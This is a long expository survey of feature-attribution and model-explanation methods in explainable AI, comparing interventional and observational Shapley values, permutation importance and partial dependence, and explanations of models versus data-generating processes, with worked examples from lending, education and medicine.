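Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the most rigorous argument for breaking the correlation between features. They distinguish a feature in the world from the number somebody enters into the algorithm. A clerk can type in a different income without changing what the applicant earns. Inside the computer, the inputs are the only causes of the output, so to find the effect of one input, the analyst should change it and leave the others alone. The analyst doesn't need to know how borrowers' actual characteristics affect one another. In their example, two binary features are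 always equal and the model uses only one, but keeping the correlation gives each feature half the credit.

Lundberg and Lee, who invented SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, defined the values with the correlation kept. This was hard to compute, so their software broke the correlation as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and they warn other researchers against changing the software to keep the correlation.

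Their experiments add less than their argument. For linear models, they calculated each feature's true contribution and found that the values computed by breaking the correlation came much closer to it. But they defined the true contribution as the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly what breaking the correlation produces in a linear model. The experiments therefore show how far apart the two kinds of value can be, but not which is right.

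### Loans, mortality and leukaemia

Chen and colleagues don't think either kind is right in general. They looked at three applications.

In the first, they used health records of 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The interventional value for body mass index was zero, but its observational value was not, because it is correlated with features in the model. Chen and colleagues suggest that observational values could help show whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out, though they admit that simply checking the correlations would also work. Anyone who took a nonzero observational value to mean that the feature was in the model would repeat ProPublica's mistake.

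For the second application, credit, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. They conclude that an applicant who wants to know how to get a loan should be given interventional values.

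The conclusion is reasonable, but the result was certain in advance. In a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is β(x − μ), where β is the feature's weight, x is the applicant's value for it, and μ is its average. This is also how much the output changes when someone sets the feature to its average. The same holds for a logistic regression, which is linear in the log-odds. The test also measures only the model's output, not whether the applicant repays.

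For the third application, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and invented a drug response, the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. The task was to recover the 40 genes. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only one of several genes that rise and fall together. Observational values gave some of the credit to genes the model had dropped, and recovered more of the 40 genes. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would prefer these values, even though they also give some credit to genes with no effect.

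However, interventional values did about as well once the researchers replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the preparatory calculation for the observational values took six hours on a laptop. Even in gene research, then, an analyst can keep the explanation faithful to the model and choose a more suitable model.

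Chen and colleagues recommend explanations that are true to the model for most applications of XAI, where people want to understand the model, and explanations that are true to the data for scientific discovery.

### Explanations as statistics of functions

If the same model and case can yield credits of either 1 and 0 or 0.6 and 0.4, the numbers mean little until someone says what they measure. This is the main complaint of *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, a position paper by Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They regard post hoc explanations as statistics of functions and ask whether each statistic has an interpretation. A statistic has one if it formalizes an intuitive concept and the relation between the two is clear.

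They describe two ways to argue for this. One is to show that several independent attempts to formalise a concept are equivalent, as happened with computability in the 1930s. The other is to list the properties that any formalisation must have and prove that only one candidate has them all.

Shapley values are provably the only way to share out credit that satisfies certain axioms. This isn't enough for them to pass on the second count, because the axioms concern the game v, and the proof doesn't cover how to turn a model into a game. One axiom requires that a player who adds nothing gets no credit. Janzing and colleagues show that observational values satisfy it for the game while giving credit to an input the model doesn't use. So we can't use the proof to choose between the two pairs of credits.

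Bordt and colleagues think that most methods for assigning credit to features lack an interpretation. These methods are all meant to identify which features were important for a prediction, but their results differ so much that they can't all be formalising the same concept. A counterfactual explanation does better because it answers a definite question, which is what would have to change for the prediction to be different. The answer also clearly applies to one applicant and may not help another.

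Proponents of this view want researchers to state which question a method answers and users to stop drawing other conclusions from it. A bank that wants to show its model is fair, for example, should calculate a measure of fairness rather than rely on a Shapley value of zero for ethnicity. If a method has no clear interpretation, benchmarks can't supply one. Testing the mean and the median on sample datasets wouldn't show which is the better summary, because they answer different questions.

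In their view, an explanation should describe the model, but the data still affect it, since the credit of 0.4 for x₂ depends on the correlation between the features. They warn against inferring real-world causes from an explanation and list this among the common errors.

### Applicants who could not exist

The main objection to breaking correlations is that it produces impossible cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among features, describes the dispute. Janzing and colleagues recommend interventional values for almost every use. Aas, Jullum and Løland, who write about risk management, object that these values depend on the model's behavior at points that never occur in real data, so highly correlated features can get implausibly large credits.

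The objection applies to many other methods, including permutation importance and partial dependence (the average prediction as one feature is set to each value in turn), which some researchers use to estimate the DGP. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses sex and pregnancy. If an analyst shuffles the pregnancy column, half of the pregnant people in the new table may be men. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model has to extrapolate.

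Hooker and Mentch, who published a later version with Zhou in 2021, tested how much this matters. They generated data from a formula with ten features. The first five had the same weight, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9. A random forest and a neural network trained on 2,000 cases ranked these two above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a larger weight. When all the features were independent, the rankings were correct. A linear model's rankings were correct in both cases.

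A smaller example shows why. The target is x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ has no effect on it. The two features are strongly correlated, so the data lie along a diagonal. Near the diagonal, the forest's predictions depend almost entirely on x₁. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree predicts an average of training targets from one end of the diagonal or the other, and the predictions change with x₂. Shuffling x₂ moves many cases into these corners, which makes x₂ appear to matter.

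The forest's output does depend on x₂ in the corners, so the measure describes the forest correctly even though it is wrong about the formula behind the data. Hooker and Mentch judge the measures by that formula. Someone who wants to explain only the model could accept all their results and reply that the fault they found is in the forest, and that the explanation described it correctly.

The formula doesn't even determine which ranking of the features is correct. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-authored, reused the formula. Hooker and Mentch expected the two correlated features to rank level with the others of equal weight. In the newer paper, the correct importance of each falls from 0.17 to 0.03 when the correlation is 0.9, which puts them below a feature with half their weight. Hooker and Mentch's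 estimand (the quantity they mean to estimate) is a feature's effect in the formula, while the newer paper's is the information a feature adds to what the remaining features provide.

Freiesleben and König make a version of the objection that doesn't require knowing the data generating process. Models trained on the same cases that perform equally well still disagree where there are no data. They compare asking a model to extrapolate to asking a five-year-old about algebraic topology. People usually want to know how a model behaves on the kind of case it was built for, and an average that includes impossible cases is hard to interpret.

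Chen and colleagues' experiments can't settle this because all their models are linear. A linear model follows the same straight line outside the data as inside, so breaking correlations does no visible harm. In a model with interaction terms, the harm can be large. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues fitted a regression with interactions to the Boston Housing data. For one house worth $8,800, the model predicted $6,000, but the Shapley value for the property tax rate was $448,000. One of the predictions used to calculate that value was −$1 million. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected.

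The remedies have drawbacks. Hooker and Mentch suggest dropping or shuffling a feature and then training the model again, but the resulting explanation describes a new model, while the refused applicant is asking about the old one. They also suggest drawing new values for a feature only from those that are plausible given the other features, which requires a second model to predict that feature. Borgonovo and colleagues' main proposal is a version of this second approach.

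However, an analyst can use realistic inputs without giving credit to unused features. Suppose the model that returns x₁ predicts the target perfectly. With squared error, ordinary shuffling gives x₁ an importance of 2. Drawing only plausible values lowers this to 0.72, because much of x₁ can already be predicted from x₂. But x₂ gets 0 with both methods, because changing it can't alter the output. Its credit of 0.4 arises because observational Shapley values treat a feature as evidence about the others.

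### When strange inputs are the right test

Freiesleben and König concede that probing a model outside the data is useful for debugging and checking its robustness. The model will return a number for any input, and after deployment nobody can guarantee the inputs will resemble the training data. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries on a form with 130 factors, more than half of the forms will contain an error. Some of those forms will describe people who can't exist, and the model will still score them.

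An audit for discrimination may also need unusual inputs. To find out whether the bank's model uses ethnicity directly, the auditor changes an applicant's ethnicity and keeps everything else the same, including the name and postcode. Few real people may match the resulting profile, but changing the postcode as well would mix the effects of ethnicity and postcode.

Neither use requires averaging strange cases with ordinary ones. A developer can't do much with a credit of 448 for property tax, but can look up the input that produced −1,000 and decide whether the model will ever have to value a house like that.

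## The view that models should be explained to learn about the data generating process

An economist who studies house prices wants to know what makes real houses expensive. A good model interests her because it may have learned this, so she has little use for its valuation of a house that could not exist. Freiesleben and colleagues call this scientific inference and distinguish it from model audit, in which someone examines a model to find faults or check that it meets legal and ethical standards. They think many disputes about explanation methods come from confusing the two. An auditor may well care what one part of a neural network does, but a scientist cares about a property of the model only if it corresponds to something in the world.

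In traditional scientific models, every part represents something in the world. Newton's model of the Earth and the Moon has masses, distances and a gravitational constant, and anyone who understands the model can learn about the sky from it. But somebody has to build such a model by hand, and its assumptions may be wrong. Neural networks need fewer assumptions and often predict better, but their parts are no use for learning about the world in this way. In one image network, for example, the same unit responds strongly to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

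Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that scientists should stop trying to interpret a model's individual parts and instead treat the whole model as a stand-in for the data generating process. They propose examining the model from outside with what they call property descriptors. The analyst fits the model first, then uses it to explain the process.

### From a question about students to an answer

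Their example again uses the Portuguese students. A teacher wants to know how maths grades are related to Portuguese grades, and has a neural network that predicts maths grades from all the recorded features.

The first step is to write the question as an estimand, here E[Y | X_p], the average maths grade Y among students with the Portuguese grade X_p. This quantity describes the students and does not depend on any trained network.

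Next, the analyst checks whether an ideal predictor would contain the answer. Its output depends on how training penalises errors. For each combination of features, it returns the average target under squared error, the median under absolute error, and the probability of every label under cross-entropy, a common penalty for classifiers. If training only counts wrong labels, it returns the most common label.

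The students' network was trained with squared error, so its ideal counterpart is f(X) = E[Y | X]. That function uses all the features, while the teacher asked about one. Averaging over the others closes the gap:

E[Y | X_p] = E[f(X) | X_p]

Suppose 60% of the students with a 12 in Portuguese study a lot and average 13 in maths, and the other 40% study little and average 10. The average for everyone with a 12 is 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 10 = 11.8. The analyst needs f to get the two averages and the feature distribution to get the two shares. The property descriptor, in this case conditional partial dependence, is the recipe for computing the answer from them. Freiesleben and colleagues require a descriptor to be continuous, so that a model close to the ideal one gives an answer close to the right one.

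In the third step, the fitted network f̂ replaces f and the students in the table replace the true distribution. Some grades are rare, so the researchers made six extra copies of the data and raised or lowered the Portuguese grade in each by one, two or three points. They argue that grades already vary by about that much because students have bad days and teachers mark inconsistently. Averaging the network's predictions at each grade gave a curve in which maths grades depended on Portuguese grades only between about 8 and 17.

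The copies even produce an estimate for a Portuguese grade of 3, which no student had. This estimate is based on students with somewhat different grades, whose study habits and family background are left unchanged. If students who really get a 3 differ in those respects, the estimate averages over students who don't represent them.

The last step is to estimate the error in the answer. Some of this error arises because f̂ differs from f, and some because the table has a limited number of students. The researchers estimated both by refitting the network and repeating the calculation on resampled data. Their intervals were narrow between 8 and 17 and wide outside that range, and most of the uncertainty came from the model. The flat ends of the curve may therefore not be real.

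Other questions need other descriptors. To find out whether the Portuguese grade carries information about maths that the remaining features lack, the researchers replaced it with values that were plausible given those features and measured how much the error grew. The 90% interval for the increase excluded zero, so they concluded that it does. For a student with a poor maths grade and six absences, they looked for similar, realistic students with better expected grades and found that three absences went with a better one. (This doesn't mean that she would have done better by attending more often.)

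Starting from the estimand also helps when methods disagree. Two descriptors with the same estimand must converge to the same answer, given enough data and a good enough model. If they still disagree under those conditions, they have different estimands, and the scientist has to decide which one fits her question.

### What partial dependence and permutation importance estimate

Molnar and colleagues work this out for two of the most popular methods. Let S be the feature of interest and C all the others, and let a tilde mark values that the analyst draws afresh. Partial dependence (PD) and permutation importance (PFI) are then

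PD(x) = E[f̂(x, X̃_C)]

PFI = E[L(Y, f̂(X̃_S, X_C))] − E[L(Y, f̂(X))]

where L is the penalty for an error. Both formulas describe the model. Molnar and colleagues define the corresponding properties of the process by putting the true function f where f̂ stands. These are the quantities that a scientist wants, and the values from the fitted model are estimates of them. Whether they are also the right standard for an explanation of the model is a separate matter.

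The estimand isn't complete until the analyst specifies how to draw the new values. Suppose f returns x₁ in the earlier case of two features with a correlation of 0.8. The partial dependence of x₂ is then a flat line at zero if the analyst ignores the correlation, and 0.8x₂ if the analyst keeps it. Both are true of the process. Ignoring the correlation can also leave the estimand undefined, because f(x) is an average over real cases with features x, and some combinations of features, such as being male and pregnant, have no real cases.

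For squared error and draws that keep the correlation, a theorem in the article amounts to a simple formula for importance:

PFI of the model = 2 E[Cov(f, f̂ | X_C)]

Here the covariance measures how much the model and the true function vary together as the feature changes and the others stay fixed. When the true function takes the place of the model, the covariance becomes that function's variance. If the true weight of an independent feature is 1 and the model's weight is 1.2, the feature's estimated importance is 20% too high. If the model has shrunk the weight to 0.5, the estimated importance is half the true value.

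The formula also shows that the same importance score can be informative for inference and misleading for an audit. Suppose the bank's model uses ethnicity, which adds nothing to the other features as a predictor of default. Then f does not vary with ethnicity, so the covariance and the importance are both zero, however much weight the model gives ethnicity. Replacing one value of ethnicity with another leaves the average error unchanged. An economist would be right to conclude that ethnicity adds no information about default, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores it.

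### Bias, refits and intervals that are too narrow

Three kinds of error make the estimate differ from the true quantity. Bias is the difference between f and the average model the learning algorithm would produce over many training sets. Variance between refits arises because each training set yields a slightly different model. Monte Carlo error arises because the analyst averages over a limited number of sampled values.

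Molnar and colleagues prove that if the algorithm is right on average, so is partial dependence. The same holds for permutation importance with squared error, provided the draws keep the correlations between features. But an analyst can't estimate the variance between refits from a single fitted model. Calculating the model's partial dependence on more and more rows shrinks the Monte Carlo error towards zero and makes the curve look very precise, even though another training set might have produced a different curve.

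They therefore refit the model about 15 times on different parts of the data, calculate the curve or the importance each time, and average the results. The spread of the values gives a confidence interval. With only one dataset, however, the training sets overlap, so the models are more alike than models trained on independent data would be, and the interval is too narrow.

To correct this, they use an adjustment Nadeau and Bengio devised for estimates of prediction error. The usual estimate of the variance of an average over m refits is the variance among the refits times 1/m. The adjustment replaces 1/m with 1/m + n₂/n₁, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of training and test cases. With 15 refits, each trained on 63.2% of the data, the factor rises from 0.07 to 0.65, which makes the interval about three times as wide. The adjustment is rough because it assumes the effect of the overlap depends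 only on how many cases the training sets share.

To test the intervals, the researchers simulated a linear process, y = x₁ − x₂ + noise, and a non-linear one,

y = x₁ − √(1 − x₂) + x₃x₄ + (x₄/10)² + noise

with features spread evenly between 0 and 1. They fitted linear models, decision trees and random forests to 100 or 1,000 cases and repeated each experiment 10,000 times. A 95% interval should contain its target value in 95% of the repetitions. When every refit got fresh data, 94% or 95% did. The table shows the results for the non-linear process when the refits had to share 1,000 cases, which the researchers resampled with the bootstrap.

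| Model | PD, uncorrected | PD, corrected | PFI, uncorrected | PFI, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 41% | 89% | 25% | 67% |
| Random forest | 38% | 86% | 41% | 89% |
| Decision tree | 59% | 97% | 58% | 97% |

The correction helps, but the intervals for a linear model's permutation importance are still much too narrow. Drawing the training sets without replacement usually gave lower coverage than the bootstrap, down to 59% with the correction. Adding refits beyond about 20 hardly narrowed the intervals, and coverage kept falling, because the same cases contain only a limited amount of information.

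The linear model scores 89% for partial dependence, even though no straight line can match this process, because the researchers counted how often an interval contained the average over all possible refits, not the truth about the process. Suppose the true relation is y = x² for x between 0 and 1. The best straight line is x − 1/6, which gives 0.33 at x = 0.5, where the true value is 0.25. With more data, the interval narrows around 0.33 and eventually excludes the true value. The table therefore measures whether the intervals capture the variance, and leaves out bias.

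A second simulation did have a known partial dependence as its target. The data generating process was a weighted sum of five independent features plus noise, and the models were a linear regression and a Gaussian process, a flexible method with a built-in measure of uncertainty. Intervals from refitting had coverage of 95% to 97%. Intervals from the models' own formulas, which ignore Monte Carlo error, had coverage of about 35% for the linear regression and about 70% for the Gaussian process. This is the better evidence for the approach, but it comes from an easy case in which the regression had exactly the right form. In practice nobody knows the right form, and Molnar and colleagues admit that bias is hard to test for. Some common techniques, such as the Lasso, deliberately add bias to make predictions more stable.

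In their application to real data, they predicted heart disease in 918 patients with a random forest and calculated the importance of each feature. Cholesterol ranked near the top in a single forest, but in the average over 15 refits, sex and a measurement from an exercise test ranked above it. Only the slope of a segment of the electrocardiogram and the type of chest pain had intervals that excluded zero. The curve for age had a bump at around 50 that became smoother in the average, so it was probably due in part to chance in fitting the forest. The intervals don't include the error from the extra models that the researchers needed to draw realistic feature values.

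### How good the model has to be

Everything in this approach depends on f̂ being close to f, which is harder to establish than it sounds. The squared error of a model has two parts:

E[(Y − f̂)²] = E[(Y − f)²] + E[(f − f̂)²]

A model's error combines scatter that nobody could predict from the features with the distance between the model and the process. An analyst sees only the sum. The students' network had an error of 8.9. If nearly all of that is scatter, the network is excellent, but it might also include large mistakes. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore warn that a high error doesn't necessarily mean the model is poor.

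Comparing models is more informative because the scatter cancels out. A linear regression on all the students' features had an error of 12.4, so its squared distance from f was 3.5 larger than the network's, apart from chance in the test set. The network describes the students better, but the comparison doesn't show how well it describes them.

A model can also be close to f on average but far from it in places. For conditional partial dependence, the squared error of the curve, averaged over students, can't exceed the squared distance between f̂ and f. But students with a Portuguese grade below 8 are so rare that they hardly affect this average, so the curve could be far off at those grades. Partial dependence that ignores correlations lacks even this guarantee, because it extrapolates.

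Rudin would question the need for a black box here. Freiesleben and colleagues partly agree, saying that scientists should prefer a model with meaningful parts if it predicts well. But they reply that such models can be hard to find for complicated phenomena, and that choosing a simple model that predicts badly leads to unreliable conclusions. Their reply is weaker for the heart patients, because the random forest predicted only slightly better than an ordinary logistic regression. Their Brier scores, which measure the squared error of predicted probabilities, were 0.125 and 0.130. For that small gain, the researcher gave up coefficients with standard errors and needed refits, corrections and extra models.

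### Why good prediction does not reveal causes

Even the ideal predictor f describes the DGP only in the narrow sense. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that a property descriptor can estimate how strongly maths and Portuguese grades are associated, but not whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve a student's maths.

Partial dependence is an important exception. Suppose half the bank's borrowers are in financial trouble, and the bank phones some borrowers to offer easier terms.

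| Borrowers | Share phoned | Default if not phoned | Default if phoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| In trouble | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| Not in trouble | 20% | 20% | 10% |

A call from the bank prevents ten defaults per hundred borrowers, both among those in trouble and among the rest. But the bank mostly phones people in trouble, so 26% of the borrowers it phones default, compared with 24% of the others. Conditional partial dependence keeps the correlation between trouble and calls, so it reproduces these figures and makes the calls look slightly harmful. Partial dependence that breaks the correlation averages over all borrowers and gives default rates of 20% with a call and 30% without, which matches the true effect of ten percentage points.

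So the version that is usually worse for describing associations can be the right one for describing causal effects. That version works here because the table records who is in trouble. More generally, the recorded features must account for whatever influences both the call and the default, and none of them may be a result of the call. This is called the backdoor criterion. If the trouble is divorces that the bank never hears about, the model has only the column for calls and predicts 26% and 24% whichever way the analyst draws the values. Measuring the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because 26% and 24% are good predictions.

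Freiesleben and colleagues mention two other routes to causal knowledge. One works if the features cause the target and don't influence one another. The other is to train on data that include experiments, so the model has to keep predicting well when somebody intervenes. In each case the causal knowledge comes from assumptions or experiments, not from the explanation of the model.

### Link uncertainty

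Some philosophers think a model's opacity is not the main obstacle to learning from it. Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

Sullivan's main example is a fully transparent model. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and this continues until no more coins need to move. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin would stay where it is with only 30% of its own kind around it. The model explains how segregation could arise without institutional racism. Although every detail of the model was known, it didn't explain how any actual city became segregated until researchers found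 some evidence, years later, that people do move for such reasons. The explanation also doesn't depend on whether someone runs the model with coins or in a particular programming language.

By the same reasoning, a neural network might help scientists understand a disease even though nobody can follow its calculations, provided they have independent evidence that the features it relies on matter in the disease. Sullivan goes further in a later paper, *Do ML models represent their targets?*, comparing machine-learning models with highly idealised toy models, which can be useful to science without resembling what they are about.

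Link uncertainty differs from the model error that Freiesleben and colleagues estimate, which is a statistical distance between f̂ and f that more data of the same kind can reduce. Schelling's model lacked evidence about people's reasons for moving, and more runs on the checkerboard could not have provided it. A narrow confidence interval around a partial dependence curve doesn't reduce link uncertainty either.

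### Oh's defence of post hoc explanation

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, builds on Sullivan and on Freiesleben and colleagues. Oh argues that what matters to a scientist is how a post hoc explanation relates to the phenomenon, whereas critics usually judge it by how exactly it reproduces the model. Scientists use explanations to form hypotheses, test these on the phenomenon, and use the results to choose further explanations, a process Oh calls mediated understanding. A second principle, bounded factivity, allows an explanation to simplify as long as its users state where the simplification stops being accurate, as physicists do with idealised models.

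In the case study, Klein and colleagues trained networks on images of stained pancreatic tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes, then used several explanation methods to see what the networks relied on. The best network relied mainly on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures in the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells, rather than on the insulin-producing beta cells that most accounts of the disease emphasise. The explanations also highlighted fat cells near the islets. The researchers then measured the distance from islets to fat cells and compared it between the two groups in a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex and body mass index. The islets of diabetic patients were significantly closer to fat cells.

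This is a good example of what an explanation can contribute, because few people would have thought to measure that distance. But the evidence for the finding is the measured relationship between the tissue and the patients' actual diagnoses. Once the researchers had the hypothesis, they no longer needed the network to test it. The result is also only an association. Oh reports the suggestion that fat cells affect the islets through chemical signals, but the distances alone can't establish that.

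Rudin objects that post hoc explanations only approximate the model. Oh replies that an interpretable model only approximates the world, so anyone who accepts one imperfection should accept the other. But an explanation of a black box approximates a model that itself approximates the world, so its user has to worry about two errors, whereas the user of an interpretable model has to worry about only one. Oh concedes that the defence rests on a single case study and doesn't specify how much simplification is too much.

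In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) draw the limits more sharply than Oh had before. They argue that even a model that predicts with perfect reliability, together with a perfectly faithful explanation of it, does not justify a scientist's claim about how the phenomenon works.

Their easiest case involves networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect COVID-19 in chest x-rays. Explanations showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that radiographers use to label left and right. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches did, which confirmed the explanations. The markers were informative only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new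 hospitals.

Testing a network at new hospitals doesn't always show whether it detects disease or posture. If sick patients lie differently on the table at every hospital, a network that detects posture will pass the same tests as one that detects disease. To tell the two apart, someone has to find or create an example of a sick patient who lies like a healthy one, which requires knowledge of the disease.

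Finally, Oh and Jin imagine a model that is right about every possible input but may still reach its answers by a different process from nature's. Sullivan's paper contains an example of two processes that give the same answers. Two short programs calculate factorials, one by repeated multiplication and the other by calling itself on smaller numbers, and nobody could tell from the results alone which program had produced them. Likewise, a faithful explanation of a perfect model describes one mechanism that would produce the data, but nature may use another. Building causal assumptions into the model solves this problem only for the parts of the process those assumptions cover, and the assumptions have to come from outside the model.

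Oh and Jin allow that explanations can suggest hypotheses, but even for that purpose, scientists must relate them to existing theory or test them on the phenomenon. This view fits the diabetes case well. It is also mostly compatible with the argument for property descriptors, because by "structure" Oh and Jin mean causes and mechanisms, while Freiesleben and colleagues claim only that the descriptors reveal predictive regularities. But scientists often want more than regularities. Freiesleben and colleagues note that researchers who know they are describing a model often imply that its effects hold in the world.

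### Whether the detour is worth it

Freiesleben and colleagues concede that the teacher in their example could have answered her question without training a network, by averaging the actual maths grades of the students at each Portuguese grade. They also acknowledge a rival approach, targeted learning, in which the analyst first chooses the quantity to estimate, uses machine-learning models as an intermediate step, and then corrects the estimate for the bias these models introduce. Early comparisons suggest that targeted learning may be better suited to standard tasks such as estimating feature importance. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2025), who reviewed feature importance methods for scientific use, still describe full statistical inference from black-box models as a goal for future research.

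Freiesleben and colleagues defend explaining a model to learn about the data generating process. They say that scientists often already have a model, because they wanted predictions, and can learn something extra from it with little effort. They add that other models incorporate data and expertise that outsiders can't access. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is one of their examples.

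Freiesleben and colleagues give a stronger reason in an earlier draft, where they argue that a model can improve on the data alone when features are easy to collect but the target is hard to measure or lies in the future. For example, a bank has the features of everyone who borrowed last month but won't know for years who defaults. A good model can fill in these borrowers' expected outcomes, which gives a better picture of how features combine.

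The students' data give a rough idea of how much this could help. The squared error was 16.0 for the line based on Portuguese grades alone and 8.9 for the network. The difference is the part of the scatter that the other features account for, and even unlimited records of students without maths grades could remove no more than that. Removing all of it would make the interval around the average maths grade at a given Portuguese grade about a quarter narrower. This assumes that the new students resemble the old ones. A bank that has just changed its lending rules can't assume that last month's borrowers resemble earlier ones.

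## The view that the data generating process should be explained first

The teacher with the neural network explained a model to learn about her students. Ghidini would explain the data generating process first, so that any differences in the explanation of the model are easy to see.

Ghidini claims only that the earlier analysis "can be crucial" for finding differences, without saying that every difference is an error or fully accepting the analysis as the ground truth. The argument takes up one paragraph and has no example or experiment, so most of the support for it has to come from elsewhere.

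As part of that case, Ghidini objects, like Freiesleben and König, to judging an explanation by whether it matches what people expect. If a model works in an unexpected way, people will reject the explanation that could have revealed this.

Suppose the bank's loan officers expect income to matter most, but a sound explanation of the model ranks missed payments first. Either the officers are wrong about the borrowers or the model has learned something strange. If missed payments also come first in the data, the officers should probably change their minds. If income comes first in the data, they should look at the model, though it may still be fine, since Ghidini notes that it may favour one of several correlated features. Either way, the officers can check the model against a repeatable calculation rather than an untested expectation.

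### Faults in the data and faults in the model

Giudici and colleagues expect more from the two stages, namely that they can separate faults in the data from faults in the model.

Suppose the branch that enters late payers as defaulters has a fifth of the bank's borrowers. At every branch 10% of borrowers really default, but this one also records a default for another 20% who only paid late. Its recorded default rate is 30%, and the 1-norm measure of association between branch and recorded default is 0.13, whereas with correct records it would be zero.

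The table gives the pre hoc measure for branch, followed by the post hoc one.

| | Model matches its records | Model departs from its records |
|---|---|---|
| Records correct | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0.13 |
| Records faulty | 0.13 and 0.13 | 0.13 and 0 |

The comparison shows whether the model matches its records, but not whether the records are correct, so it doesn't reveal errors the model has learned from them.

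The bottom right cell is worse. The records there are faulty, but the model labels 10% of borrowers as defaulters at every branch, perhaps because its developers left out the branch column. This model is right about the branches, yet it is the one the comparison flags. Retraining it until the gap closed would make it reproduce the fault in the records.

The pre hoc measure isn't conclusive on its own either. A value of 0.13 is suspicious only to someone who knows that the branches should be alike. The measure would also be 0.13 if a factory near this branch had closed and 30% of the branch's customers had really defaulted.

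The measure can point to the column that needs checking. Two thirds of the branch's recorded defaulters only paid late, so an auditor who checks ten of their files at random has about a 1 in 59,000 chance of finding only real defaults. After auditing a larger sample from every branch, the bank could calculate the measure a third time, using the corrected labels. Values near 0 for the corrected labels, 0.13 for the recorded ones and 0.13 for the predictions would suggest that the fault is in the records, while values of 0, 0 and 0.13 would suggest that it is in the model. The bank can therefore separate the two kinds of fault as Giudici and colleagues intend, but it needs some data that are better than its training data.

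In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave eleven data scientists at a large technology company a table of census data with several planted faults, a trained model and a tool for explaining the model. To create one hidden fault, they replaced the ages of 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000 with 38, the average age, as careless handling of missing values might do. The model's predictions jumped at 38 as a result, but only four of the eleven noticed that something was wrong.

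One participant did check the data independently and reported, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" This participant's confidence was 7 out of 7. Comparing averages can't reveal a jump at a single age, but a finer test would also have matched the model, because the jump was in the data too.

### What the order can change

For a fixed table and a fixed model, the order of the two calculations doesn't affect the results, apart from any random resampling. One uses the features and the true targets, the other uses the features and the predictions, and neither uses the other's result. The bank could even calculate the pre hoc explanation years after it started using the model. The explanation would still be pre hoc, because calculating it doesn't require a model.

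Ghidini's reason for explaining the data generating process first, that it helps to find differences, is therefore a reason for explaining both the process and the model. The order can matter only through what people do between seeing the first result and the second.

Looking at the data early has a practical advantage. If the bank notices the odd branch before training, it can, for instance, correct its records and train once, on good data. Noticing the branch later means training again, and the bank may already have refused people who would have repaid.

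The analyst might also use the pre hoc explanation to choose features, which can go wrong. Suppose half the bank's borrowers earn euros and half earn Swiss francs, and in each group half the loans are in euros and half in francs. Of the borrowers whose loan is in the currency they earn, 4% default. Of the others, 20% do, because a change in the exchange rate can raise their payments. The default rate is then 12% for each income currency and for each loan currency. Both features therefore have a measure of exactly zero, and an analyst who dropped the weakest features before training would discard the two columns that together identify the riskiest loans. An analyst who began with a flexible model of all the columns might have found the combination.

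Analysts also decide how to represent each feature. Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, show that ordinary choices, such as how to group ages into bands or encode race, can change a feature's SHAP importance. They warn that somebody could use this to hide discrimination. An analyst who already knows that age is strongly associated with default may choose different age bands, intentionally or not.

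*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* points out that many equally accurate models can rely on different features. An analyst who has seen the pre hoc ranking can therefore pick the model whose explanation best matches it. That may be a sensible choice, but the match is then no longer evidence that the model is sound, because the analyst used it to choose the model.

### How analysts read a surprising result

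The order might also affect how carefully people read the second explanation. Studies of data scientists and other users suggest that many don't read explanations very critically.

After watching the eleven participants, Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 data scientists. They showed about half the respondents explanations with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw these explanations had less confidence in the model. But they were no more likely to voice a suspicion about the data or the model, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. Across all groups, roughly two thirds gave a favourable rating. Respondents with more machine learning experience were more cautious.

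Later work supports this. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that users infer information that explanations don't contain, especially when the explanations are easy to understand. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined 3,735 cases of people working with AI and Shapley explanations. The explanations consistently raised the analysts' confidence without improving their performance. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) reports that data scientists accept an explanation more readily if it fits what they already believe.

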